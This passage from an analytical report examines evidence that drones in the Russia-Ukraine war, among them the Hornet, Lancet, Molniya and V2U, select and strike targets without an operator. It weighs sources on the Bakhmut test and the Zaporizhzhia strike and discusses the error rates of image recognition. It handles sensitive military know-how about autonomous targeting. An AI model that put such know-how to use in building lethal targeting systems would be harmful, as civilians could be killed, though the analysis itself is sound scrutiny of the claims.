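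The Insider gives the most detailed account of how the Hornet picks targets. The software compares the camera image with reference pictures of equipment. It can also use details such as a vehicle's size, the black number plates of the Russian military and the letters V and Z that mark Russian vehicles. It ranks what it finds and offers options to the operator, who "only has to confirm" one. If the drone loses contact with its base, it selects a target and attacks without confirmation.

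Other sources support parts of this. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site Militarnyi, draws on Russian studies of wreckage and on press reports. According to the article, the operator sees prompts naming the types of target detected and independently decides which to attack. The drone can fly its route with little communication, but the article doesn't say that the drone chooses a target when contact fails. The newsletter Trench Art reports that the Hornet recognises military targets automatically and can steer to a hit after the operator loses contact. That could mean only that the drone finishes an attack on a target someone had already approved.

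The closest thing to a second source is an anonymous officer in the First Corps Azov, a Ukrainian National Guard formation that flies Hornets and another fixed-wing drone, the Darts. In TWZ's 2026 interview, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, the officer said that in autonomous mode the software can recognise a target's type and attack it, and that "all of these processes can happen without the involvement of the operator." But the unit's policy is that the operator decides whether to strike.

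Two sources support the claim that the drone can select and attack a target alone, and one of them uses the drone. Only The Insider reports that it does so whenever contact fails. The officer's answers neither confirm nor rule this out. The officer says at one point that a person "usually" makes the final decision and the drone can act alone "if necessary", but at another that the decision belongs "exclusively" to the operator. The two statements cannot both describe a Hornet that has lost its link and still has fuel for an attack, unless the unit switches off the autonomous mode or counts a lost link as a necessity.

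Azov has modified its Hornets, so operator control is less likely to work the same way on every Hornet. The basic model has a range of about 50 kilometres. Azov changed the propulsion, added Starlink terminals and other links it keeps secret, and now reaches 250 kilometres. Better links give the operator more chance to confirm a target. Shumlianskyi says the drone also has a programmable self-destruct mode that varies with the configuration. Two units could therefore fly the same model with different rules for what it does when it loses contact.

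Range also affects the error rate. Azov assigns each unit a section of road, sends the drones out "in hunting mode" and takes priorities from intelligence, such as a type of vehicle with a type of cargo. A road such as the one from Rostov through Mariupol to Donetsk probably carries far more civilian traffic than one close to the front, so a smaller share of the vehicles are military and a larger share of the flags would be wrong. Number plates and painted letters could help distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, but mud can hide them, and an unmarked army truck may look exactly like a civilian one.

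The operator has little time to correct a mistake after lock-on. Shumlianskyi puts the lock-on distance at 300 to 500 metres, the cruising speed at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and the diving speed at up to 200. By those figures, the drone covers the remaining distance in about 5 to 18 seconds. That may be enough time to notice a bus in a clear picture, but not to consult anyone.

Hornets also make errors after locking on. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the drone, diving automatically, failed to allow for small obstacles or could not turn sharply enough. In some attacks the drone switched from its original target to infantry. Shumlianskyi thinks this may mean that the software's priority list includes the mobile teams that shoot at drones. An operator could equally have made the switch, and wreckage or video of the impact would look the same either way.

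Russian commentary on the Hornet is a poor guide to its autonomy. Фещук's *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (2026), written for the state broadcaster Vesti, reported remarks made in July 2026 by Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone company. He said the Americans had let program code both choose and destroy targets, and that a bus full of children could be hit. By October, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he was dismissing the Hornet's "smart AI" as a myth and describing preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. Kuzyakin had gone from portraying the weapon as reckless to portraying it as unimpressive, but his two statements are compatible, since a detector can still select a target when engineers fix its settings before take-off.

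TWZ shows Russian army trucks with white stripes or swirls over their dark green paint, apparently to confuse the drones' image-recognition software. The paint suggests that someone on the Russian side believes the software affects which trucks get hit, but it doesn't show whether an operator made the final decision to strike.

### Lancets on video

In mid to late 2023, Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet-3, a drone that circles before diving on its target. The operator chose the target and the software was supposed to stay locked on it. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

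The video is a rare public record of a guidance error in the war. It shows both the lock and the impact, so it is good evidence that the final steering went wrong, and the error fits the drift that trackers are prone to. It doesn't show how often this happened. Other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, though the institute found none that showed them pursuing camouflaged targets. Counting such videos would overstate the drone's success, since units choose what to publish.

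The Tyuvik, a later Russian light attack drone, kept the same division of labour. Its developers announced serial production in May 2025 and say it strikes autonomously after an operator has determined the target. A person therefore still chooses the target, and only the flight to it is autonomous.

### What investigators find in wreckage

In June 2025 the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Flesh published photographs of a downed Shahed-136, the long-range attack drone that Russia adopted from Iran. It carried a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer powerful enough to run an image detector. It also had a radio modem that let Russian operators steer it manually from up to 150 kilometres away, according to Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*.

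Ukrainian Major General Klochkov described what is probably the same type, the MS001, as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. The parts list that 3DTested reproduces also includes a thermal camera and a modem, but there the modem is for telemetry, the data a drone sends home about its flight. If Flesh is right, a Russian operator could watch the video and choose the target, whereas on Klochkov's account people might only learn what the drone had done. Klochkov was also complaining about Ukraine's slow procurement at the time, and a frightening Russian drone strengthens the case for buying faster.

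Finding a Jetson Orin computer in a drone's wreckage shows that the drone could run a detector, but not whether it did. The computer can compare the ground below with stored maps, follow an object that an operator has selected, or search for objects by itself. Hobbyists and companies also use it in civilian robots. Investigators need the software to learn whether the drone ran a detector. To learn whether a person could intervene, they need to know what radio equipment the drone carried and whether that equipment was working.

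Reports about the V2U, a smaller Russian attack drone, describe abilities that its parts alone cannot confirm. TechSpot, a technology site, reports that investigators found a Jetson Orin in one, mounted on a Chinese-made circuit board. The Institute for the Study of War had described, without naming it, a drone that is very likely the V2U. That drone has a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and a hard drive of more than 100 gigabytes. It reportedly navigates by comparing the terrain with stored images, then detects, classifies and selects a target without an operator authorising the strike.

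The camera and large drive are consistent with both terrain navigation and automatic target selection, but the drive's capacity can't show whether an operator had to authorise a strike. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert saw six of these drones flying together with wings of different colours, reportedly so that they could recognise one another. If that explanation is right, the software was interpreting camera images in flight, which is evidence of use as well as capability. It would not show that the software could distinguish an army truck from a delivery van, which is much harder than recognising a coloured wing.

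Investigators learned more from the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, because they could read the memory of one of its modules. After a Molniya killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and others. They found video cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited by Meduza (2026). The drones had also emitted no radio signals in flight. The module was unencrypted and contained images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system was trained to recognise and attack, according to The Insider.

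The target list and missing antennas together are much stronger evidence than a processor alone. The list shows what the designers wanted the drone to attack, and the missing antennas suggest that nobody could have confirmed or cancelled its choice. Somebody had still programmed the drone to fly to the area of a petrol station, according to dev.ua. TechRadar noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya carried. The examiners were Ukrainian and had an interest in the result, though other experts could check this kind of physical evidence.

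Recovered drones are also a small and skewed sample. A warhead that works tends to destroy the computer beside it, so investigators see more of the drones that failed or were shot down. A computer found in one Shahed may come from a test batch of ten or a production run of thousands.

### How common these systems are

The firmest figure for AI-enhanced drones dates from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, according to CSIS. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that year, so the purchase was equivalent to about one in 200. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in spring 2025 Russia launched what was probably the V2U 30 to 50 times a day, in test groups of two to six. If Russia had kept up that rate for a year, it would have launched between 11,000 and 18,000, but no published count shows that it did.

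These numbers are why both institutes were so cautious in 2025. CSIS concluded that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, because systems typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's phrase "not at scale" still allowed for individual cases, and the institute itself reported a Russian drone that needed no authorisation.

A year later, the tone of the reports had changed. In January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, described drones on both sides that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own. By May, Hornets were so numerous that they occasionally filmed each other over Russian supply routes, according to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026). These encounters are weak evidence of the total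 number, since drones patrolling the same few roads will meet sooner than drones spread over a whole front. Shumlianskyi also counted a large number of units with Hornets in service in May, and Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) likewise described the drones as numerous in July. None of these sources gave a production figure.

The number of drones with some AI on board has probably grown. Several outlets report it, Ukrainian officers describe daily use, and Russia has changed how it paints and protects its trucks. An analyst from Ukraine's 413th drone regiment also said in August that drones could finish a mission after jamming cut the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

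There is much less evidence that people have been removed from targeting decisions. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could recognise targets but not yet fully replace the operator. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reported that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Zelenskyy has every reason to alarm the countries that supply Ukraine, but he still described this as a future change.

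Part of the contrast between 2025 and 2026 comes from how sources use terms. The Institute for the Study of War did not count a drone that merely locks onto a chosen target as fully AI-enabled, whereas much of the later coverage calls any drone with onboard recognition an AI drone. CSIS found that Ukrainian officials use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines by remote control, though the attack could be mistaken for one carried out by AI.

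Even an exact count of Hornets would not show how many targets software had selected, because the same drone can fly with or without an operator confirming the target.

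## Reports of strikes made without an operator

Two attacks in this war come closest to a documented case of a machine choosing what to strike and killing people. One was a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in about 2024, known publicly almost entirely from one businessman's account. The other was a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that killed three civilians. Most of the physical evidence about that strike comes from other drones of the same type. In both cases people sent the drones to a particular place, and the dispute is about what the software decided once the drones arrived.

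### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about an experiment roughly two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", in which their software searched an area and attacked whatever it found. The drones had no link to anyone and sent back no video. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling of the interview, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), people later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

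Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for the test, and it is unclear how he knows about it. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his and says his company has not repeated the trial. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he said his present company took no part but that he had first-hand information. Both accounts could be true if he supplied the drones through an earlier business. First-hand information could mean that he watched the test or that the crew told him about it. His account is more likely to contain errors if he heard it from the crew.

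He also has a reason to make autonomy look proven. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who moved into drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, and that he wants Ukraine to change its reported ban on fully autonomous final targeting. But he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, an awkward place to describe a test that seems to conflict with Ukraine's own rule. He is therefore less likely to have invented the test outright, though he could have exaggerated.

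The retellings do not name the unit that launched the drones, so outsiders cannot ask the crew what settings they used or check the story against the unit's records. The retellings also differ on the date. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, while Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, most of which took place in 2023.

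The link between the drones and the deaths is also an inference. Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar saw some of the heaviest fighting of the war, and dead soldiers and wrecked trucks were common there. Shells, mines or piloted drones could have killed the soldiers and wrecked the truck before the quadcopters arrived. Pictures of the same spot from shortly before the test would help rule that out, but none are public. Even if the quadcopters did kill the soldiers, the software may have picked the truck as its target while the soldiers happened to be standing beside it.

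Ten drones reportedly hit about three targets, a far more modest result than Kokhanovskyy's description, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If each hit took one drone, some seven others found nothing, crashed, or struck something that the later flights did not spot. These figures are not enough to calculate the software's recall or precision, which would require a list of everything in the area, including whatever the drones flew past. A low success rate would fit the poor image recognition of small drones at the time.

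Kokhanovskyy described the test as a one-off. One academic told *New Scientist* it must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better militarily. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), relaying a report by the technology site Ars Technica, adds that such a mission needs careful planning and risks hitting civilians or friendly troops. It also quotes a Ukrainian commander who says his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. His statement covers only his own pilots, so another unit could still have run the test.

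Kyiv has not confirmed the test, but its silence is little evidence either way. Its official position is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so it would have little reason to confirm such a test.

Later commentary has confused the meaning of "Terminator". Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert, told Komersant Ukrainian that it is software that takes over when a drone loses its link. He said this poses no risk to friendly forces because the drone is too far away to return, but he did not address the risk to civilians. Kokhanovskyy described a hunting mode that people turned on deliberately. Software could choose targets more often under Svitan's description, because a fallback could take over on any flight that meets jamming, not only when somebody orders it.

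Some retellings sound more certain than the evidence justifies. In June, Small Wars Journal wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and it changed "a couple of soldiers" to two. Its August article more cautiously said "if confirmed".

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then picked a target there by itself. They say the software could recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank.

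Serhii Minaiev, who heads air defence in Zaporizhzhia, said of the attack that machines were now making decisions to strike, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report. But by the investigators' account, the machine's decision played a small part. People chose a petrol station in a city as the target, and the software may then have chosen a tank there. Three people died because the drone could not steer past a wall.

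These deaths can be explained without a misclassification. A more accurate detector would not have made the attack safer for civilians, because software that worked perfectly would have flown the drone into a propane tank at a petrol station, which could easily have killed more people. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but the planners still have to weigh the expected civilian harm, and they have to do so before launch if nobody can call the drone back.

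The evidence that the drone chose its own target comes mostly from other drones. Meduza reports that it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Some drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Officials showed *New York Times* reporters two of these, each containing an Nvidia module, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that made the fatal strike. Tu.no reports that the data Ukraine analysed also came from unexploded drones. Nvidia recognised its Jetson Orin in the photographs, so there is little doubt about the hardware.

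The best evidence that software picked the target is the list of target types in the code. The radio silence and missing antennas don't show this, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent. A fibre-optic drone would be silent too, though it would leave behind a spool and cable. The terrain images stored in the module could have been there only for navigation. The fatal drone probably carried the same software as the others, but it may have hit the building before it began searching for a tank.

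Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her view carries some weight because she had earlier argued against exaggerated claims. In March 2025 she said that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine, according to Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. She also told *The New York Times* that the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. The wreckage supports this narrower claim well.

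There may have been other such attacks. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Before the July strike, Ukrainians had found similar wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Nobody has published a count of how many of these drones reached a target or what they hit.

### Ukrainian announcements

Mykhailo Fedorov has made several statements that seem to confirm strikes without an operator. In May 2025, as minister for digital transformation, he announced the first combat use of a "mother drone" that can carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines. He said AI "independently identifies and selects targets", according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says*. The listed targets were aircraft, air defences and critical infrastructure. His statement describes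 what the system can do, but the smaller drones may not have chosen their own targets in that first combat use.

On 8 June 2026, two days before the *New Scientist* report, Fedorov said that Ukrainian drones were already intercepting Shaheds autonomously. NV's *Ukrainian drones now autonomously intercepting Shaheds, DM Fedorov says* explains that the technology automates 95 per cent of the process, but the operator still watches the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. The targets are also unmanned drones, so his statement does not confirm that machines have chosen to attack people.

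By the end of July Fedorov had left the defence ministry. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that he told *The New York Times* that systems that attack independently belong to the "next stage" of military development. Meduza, citing the same newspaper, reports that he also said Ukraine was testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The two statements are compatible if the tests are preparation for wider use. The Crimean tests are the better evidence that Ukraine is trying such weapons now, because a former minister acknowledged them himself. However, no deaths from them have been reported, and Fedorov has long promoted autonomous weapons, so details of an actual strike would be stronger evidence than another announcement.

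### The Libyan precedent

An earlier case comes from Libya, where forces allied with the Tripoli government used drones in 2020 against retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reporting on the fighting mentioned the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many news outlets took this description of the weapon as a report that a drone had hunted down and killed people by itself.

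The panel did not tie any particular death to a Kargu-2 or give evidence that one had selected its own target in a specific attack. The manufacturer, STM, later said that an operator has to choose the target. STM had a commercial interest in saying so, but its denial left the capability in dispute, and the public had no documented case of its use.

Kokhanovskyy's account goes further than the UN panel's, because he says that people turned on the autonomous mode and that deaths followed. However, unlike the panel, he was selling drones. Small Wars Journal's August article says the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people, but this overlooks the Libyan report. Which use came first also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and states have not agreed on a definition.

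### What would prove that a machine chose

An investigator would have to establish that the software could select a target, that this function was on during the flight, that no person picked the object, and that the attack caused the deaths. If the code in the wreckage is readable, as it was in the Molniyas, the investigator can check whether the software could select a target. To find out whether the function was on, the investigator needs the settings loaded before launch or a crew member willing to describe them.

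The third is the hardest to prove. The best evidence would be a drone log of the time of each detection, its label and confidence score, the moment the software locked on, and any command from an operator. Onboard video with the detector's boxes overlaid would also show what else was in view, such as a bus that the software did not select or a second truck that it ranked lower. Recordings of radio traffic could support the log by showing that no commands reached the drone. For the fourth, investigators could use footage of the impact from another drone, or pictures from just before and after it, together with a medical examination of the dead.

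A successful strike usually destroys the drone's log, which is why the Zaporizhzhia drones whose data survived do not include the one that killed someone. Small Wars Journal points out that without a data link, there may be no operator's log or video on the ground either. An army could get proof by sending a second drone to film the attack and keeping a copy of the attack drone's settings, but in the 2024 test, piloted drones arrived only afterwards.

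The side that launches the drone therefore holds the best evidence, and may have legal or diplomatic reasons to keep that evidence secret. Its enemy may recover the wreckage but has an interest in how people interpret it. Ukraine could strengthen the Zaporizhzhia case by giving an outside laboratory complete copies of the data from several drones. The laboratory could check that the copies match and look for signs of tampering.

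If a drone keeps a link for part of its flight, an operator could have approved the target before contact failed. Reporters looking into the Hornet could not establish what part AI plays in its decisions to strike, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). The manufacturer would not comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not respond. A record from the operator's control station could show whether a person approved a particular strike, if it recorded when the link failed and any target the operator had confirmed by then.

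## Measured errors of image recognition

Judging whether the software is usually right requires error rates, because a complete record of one strike would show only whether it was right on that occasion. The most widely quoted rate in this war comes from the Ukrainian government. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reports that on 8 October 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said the AI in DELTA detected Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70 per cent accuracy for "unique" units. The announcement did not define accuracy. It could mean that the software misses three in ten Russian vehicles, which lets them escape attack, or that three in ten of the objects it flags are not Russian vehicles, which can put civilian vehicles on a target list.

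### What the 70 per cent measures

The 70 per cent figure for Avengers is probably recall, the share of real targets in view that the software identifies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* (May 2025) says Avengers identifies 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (August 2026) gives the figure as 70 per cent of "all enemy targets". Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an article the ministry prepared, says the software can "recognize and classify" 70 per cent. On that stricter reading, a tank that the software found but labelled as a truck would count as a failure.

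If the figure is recall, these announcements do not give the precision. A detector that drew a box around every object in view would have a recall of 100 per cent but would be useless. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* says that updates "significantly reduced false detections and repeated triggers on static objects", but gives no rates from before or after them. This gap is serious because the software was processing more than 100,000 video streams a month by August 2026. Even one false positive in every ten streams would leave staff with more than 10,000 to reject each month.

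The word "unique" probably means that a tank filmed for ten seconds counts once, not once per frame. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi et al., 2025), co-written by the ministry centre that develops DELTA, explains that boxes on single frames are of limited use to an intelligence officer, who needs to know how many separate vehicles there are. Software therefore has to link the boxes from frame to frame, which also helps to remove false positives.

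Counting by vehicle makes a high score easier to reach, because the detector gets many chances to find each one. Systems of this kind analyse about five frames a second, or 11 frames in 2.2 seconds. If a detector had only a 10 per cent chance of spotting a truck in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would find the truck within 11 frames about 69 per cent of the time. Real frames are not independent, since a truck hidden by a tree in one frame is likely to be hidden in the next, and DELTA's detector may be far better than this on each frame. But the 70 per cent figure alone does not rule out a weak detector with plenty of time. The 2.2-second average can cover only the vehicles that the software found, because a missed vehicle has no detection time.

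Kostiv and colleagues also published a benchmark of 119 combat videos from Telegram, X and YouTube, with nearly 59,000 hand-drawn boxes around military vehicles. Their system scored about 51 on a standard tracking measure, which starts at 100 and subtracts misses, false positives and mix-ups between vehicles as a percentage of the true boxes. The errors therefore came to almost half the number of true boxes. Only about 470 were mix-ups, so nearly all were missed vehicles or false positives, though the score does not separate the two. These results are only a rough guide to DELTA's live software, which may do better or worse than a research system tested on public clips.

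The official figure has hardly changed since. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's undated *Smart weapons*, which describes the situation after August 2026, still gives 70 per cent and 2.2 seconds, and UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* was still citing the 2025 numbers in October 2026. Meanwhile, the ministry added night detection, which was under development in October 2025, and widened its claim from "equipment" to "all enemy targets", a category that includes infantry. Both numbers are unlikely to have stayed exactly the same through those changes, so the ministry is probably repeating an old measurement.

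The figure also doesn't cover everything that Ukrainian drones film. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, or over 2 million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both announcements, the detector processes about one in 22 of them, and people would be finding targets in the rest without its help.

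The ministry had previously said that Avengers spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, but in December 2024 it declined to give Reuters information about the system, West Hawaii Today's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* reports. The figure counts detections, so it may include false ones and may count the same truck several times. Kostiv and colleagues' tracker struggled to recognise a vehicle that had been out of view for more than a couple of seconds, or one that two drones filmed from different angles.

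### Hits are a different measurement

Frontliner's *AI soldier* states that computer vision has raised Ukrainian forces' strike success rate from 30 to 80 per cent. It cites no source for the figures and does not specify which drones or what period they cover. The figures resemble the range CSIS collected from officers and manufacturers, so the two claims may not be independent.

Even if the rise in the success rate is real, it is weak evidence that the software recognises targets well. Suppose 100 drones set out, 30 hit their targets, 60 lose their links to jamming and 10 miss for other reasons. If terminal guidance let 50 of those 60 hit their targets, the success rate would rise to 80 per cent. The software would not need to recognise any vehicles to achieve this, because a tracker only has to follow whatever the operator selected. Hitting a civilian van would count as a success if the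 operator had selected it.

The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a Ukrainian pilot with the callsign Mex told Reuters about using AI guidance to strike what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said he could not have reached it otherwise. His account is good evidence that the guidance worked, but confirming that the object was a tank would require examining the video or the wreck.

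Troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in DELTA in June 2026, but the ministry publishes confirmed hits without the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Units also earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to record successes carefully but no similar reason to report hits on the wrong target.

### Tests on unfamiliar pictures

Public studies measure recognition directly, and their scores depend heavily on how closely the test pictures resemble the training pictures. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on a detector for thermal cameras, reports up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in recognising vehicles at distances of up to 5 kilometres. But it describes testing on "decorrelated" data, which is less like the training pictures, as a difficult problem in its own right.

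*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026), by a group of European research institutes and arms companies, describes a much harder test. The group tested eight families of publicly downloadable detectors on military footage that had never been public, so none of the models could have trained on it. The footage, 3,316 frames from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway, included snow, rain and vehicles partly hidden by trees. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, BMP-1 fighting vehicles and self-propelled guns, Soviet designs that are common in Ukraine.

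The study scored the models by average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and reaches 100 per cent for a perfect detector. The best model scored 29.3 per cent. Small objects filmed from the air, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, were the hardest to detect. A vehicle seen by a high-flying reconnaissance drone can easily be that small. On a stricter version of the score, which also requires boxes that fit the objects tightly, no model scored above 10 per cent for these small aerial objects.

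Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised one model's score on aerial pictures from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent, but lowered its score on ground-level pictures from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. The study can't fully separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place and weather, because all the aerial pictures came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway.

These scores are too harsh in one respect. Some models found a tank but drew the box without its gun barrel, and the scoring could count this as a miss, although it would hardly matter to an operator. The civilian training data had no tanks, so Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, army trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class, which made the test too easy. A model could get full marks for detecting a bus as a "vehicle", and the test did not measure whether it could tell an army truck from a delivery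 truck, the hardest part of recognition for targeting.

The European study's 29 per cent is average precision and DELTA's 70 per cent is recall, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. The models in the study were also not trained on military images, whereas Avengers Labs has millions of frames from this war. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. Their results are therefore a better guide to how a downloaded model would perform on a start-up's or volunteer group's drone than to how DELTA performs.

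Ukraine's public data also has gaps. Of the videos in Kostiv and colleagues' benchmark, 86 per cent show summer and 14 per cent winter. A system that scored 55 on the summer videos and 27 on the winter ones would average 51, and a reader could not tell from the average that its score had halved in winter. The ministry says Avengers can find camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow and low light, but has published no separate rates for those conditions. Developers of guidance modules told Reuters that their software reacts differently depending on weather and visibility.

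Thermal cameras help at night, but detectors that use them can also fail on unfamiliar pictures. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of thermal pictures and tested them on others. The objects were drones rather than vehicles, but the results show how much a change of camera and setting can matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score on unfamiliar collections ranged from 0.705 for the easiest to 0.027 for the hardest. Detectors trained on grey thermal pictures did especially badly on the hardest collection, perhaps partly because of its artificial colours, although its scenes and camera positions also differed. More training data did not reliably help, since one of the smaller training collections gave the best results on another difficult collection.

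Developers who lack thermal pictures of a new area can convert ordinary colour pictures into imitation thermal ones. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) found that this recovers a substantial part of the detection performance lost in a new area, but that real thermal pictures from the area still work much better. A colour photograph does not show whether an engine is warm, so the converter has to estimate this from the vehicles in its training data. An army truck that has stood cold under a net all night may therefore look quite different in a real thermal picture than in an imitation.

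### The Lancet that hit debris

The best-known filmed error occurred in January 2024, when a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then struck a pile of debris. The drone failed to hold its target, so the error is more relevant to hit rates than to recognition rates, and one clip is not enough to calculate either.

Later videos suggest that the problem was more than a single accident. Lancet videos had often included a box around the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that both were missing from about two weeks of new videos, and inferred that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* found this plausible or probable, though one of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted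 that anyone could confirm it independently. Russia could also have kept the software and removed only the display from the videos.

SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* reports that later Lancets appeared to tell vehicle types apart, for instance a Soviet-designed self-propelled gun from a German Leopard 2 tank. That would be real progress, but correct labels in videos that units chose to publish don't measure the error rate any better than one wrong impact does.

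### From error rates to wrong targets

Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure for one stretch of front would not apply to another, even with a person checking the flags. The example below uses the same invented detector, which finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. It adds a human reviewer, also invented, who rejects 80 per cent of the false flags and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the true ones. The table gives the average result for 1,000 vehicles in two places.

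| | 100 of 1,000 vehicles are military | 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 9 |
| False flags | 45 | 49.5 |
| Precision before review | 67% | 15% |
| True flags after review | 85.5 | 8.6 |
| False flags after review | 9 | 9.9 |
| Precision after review | 90% | 46% |

The reviewer greatly improves precision in both places. But where military vehicles are rare, more than half of the vehicles that pass both checks are civilian, even though the software and the reviewer are no less accurate. To reach 90 per cent precision there, the reviewer would have to reject about 98 per cent of the false flags instead of 80 per cent.

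Some false detections are also harder to reject than others, which the arithmetic does not account for. The civilian vehicles that a detector misidentifies are often the ones that look military, such as an old green lorry with a canvas top, and a person looking at the same blurred frame is likely to make the same mistake. Reviewers help most when they have information the detector lacked, such as a second camera angle, a report from the ground or ten more minutes of video showing the lorry stop at a farm.

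### Why people are harder to recognise

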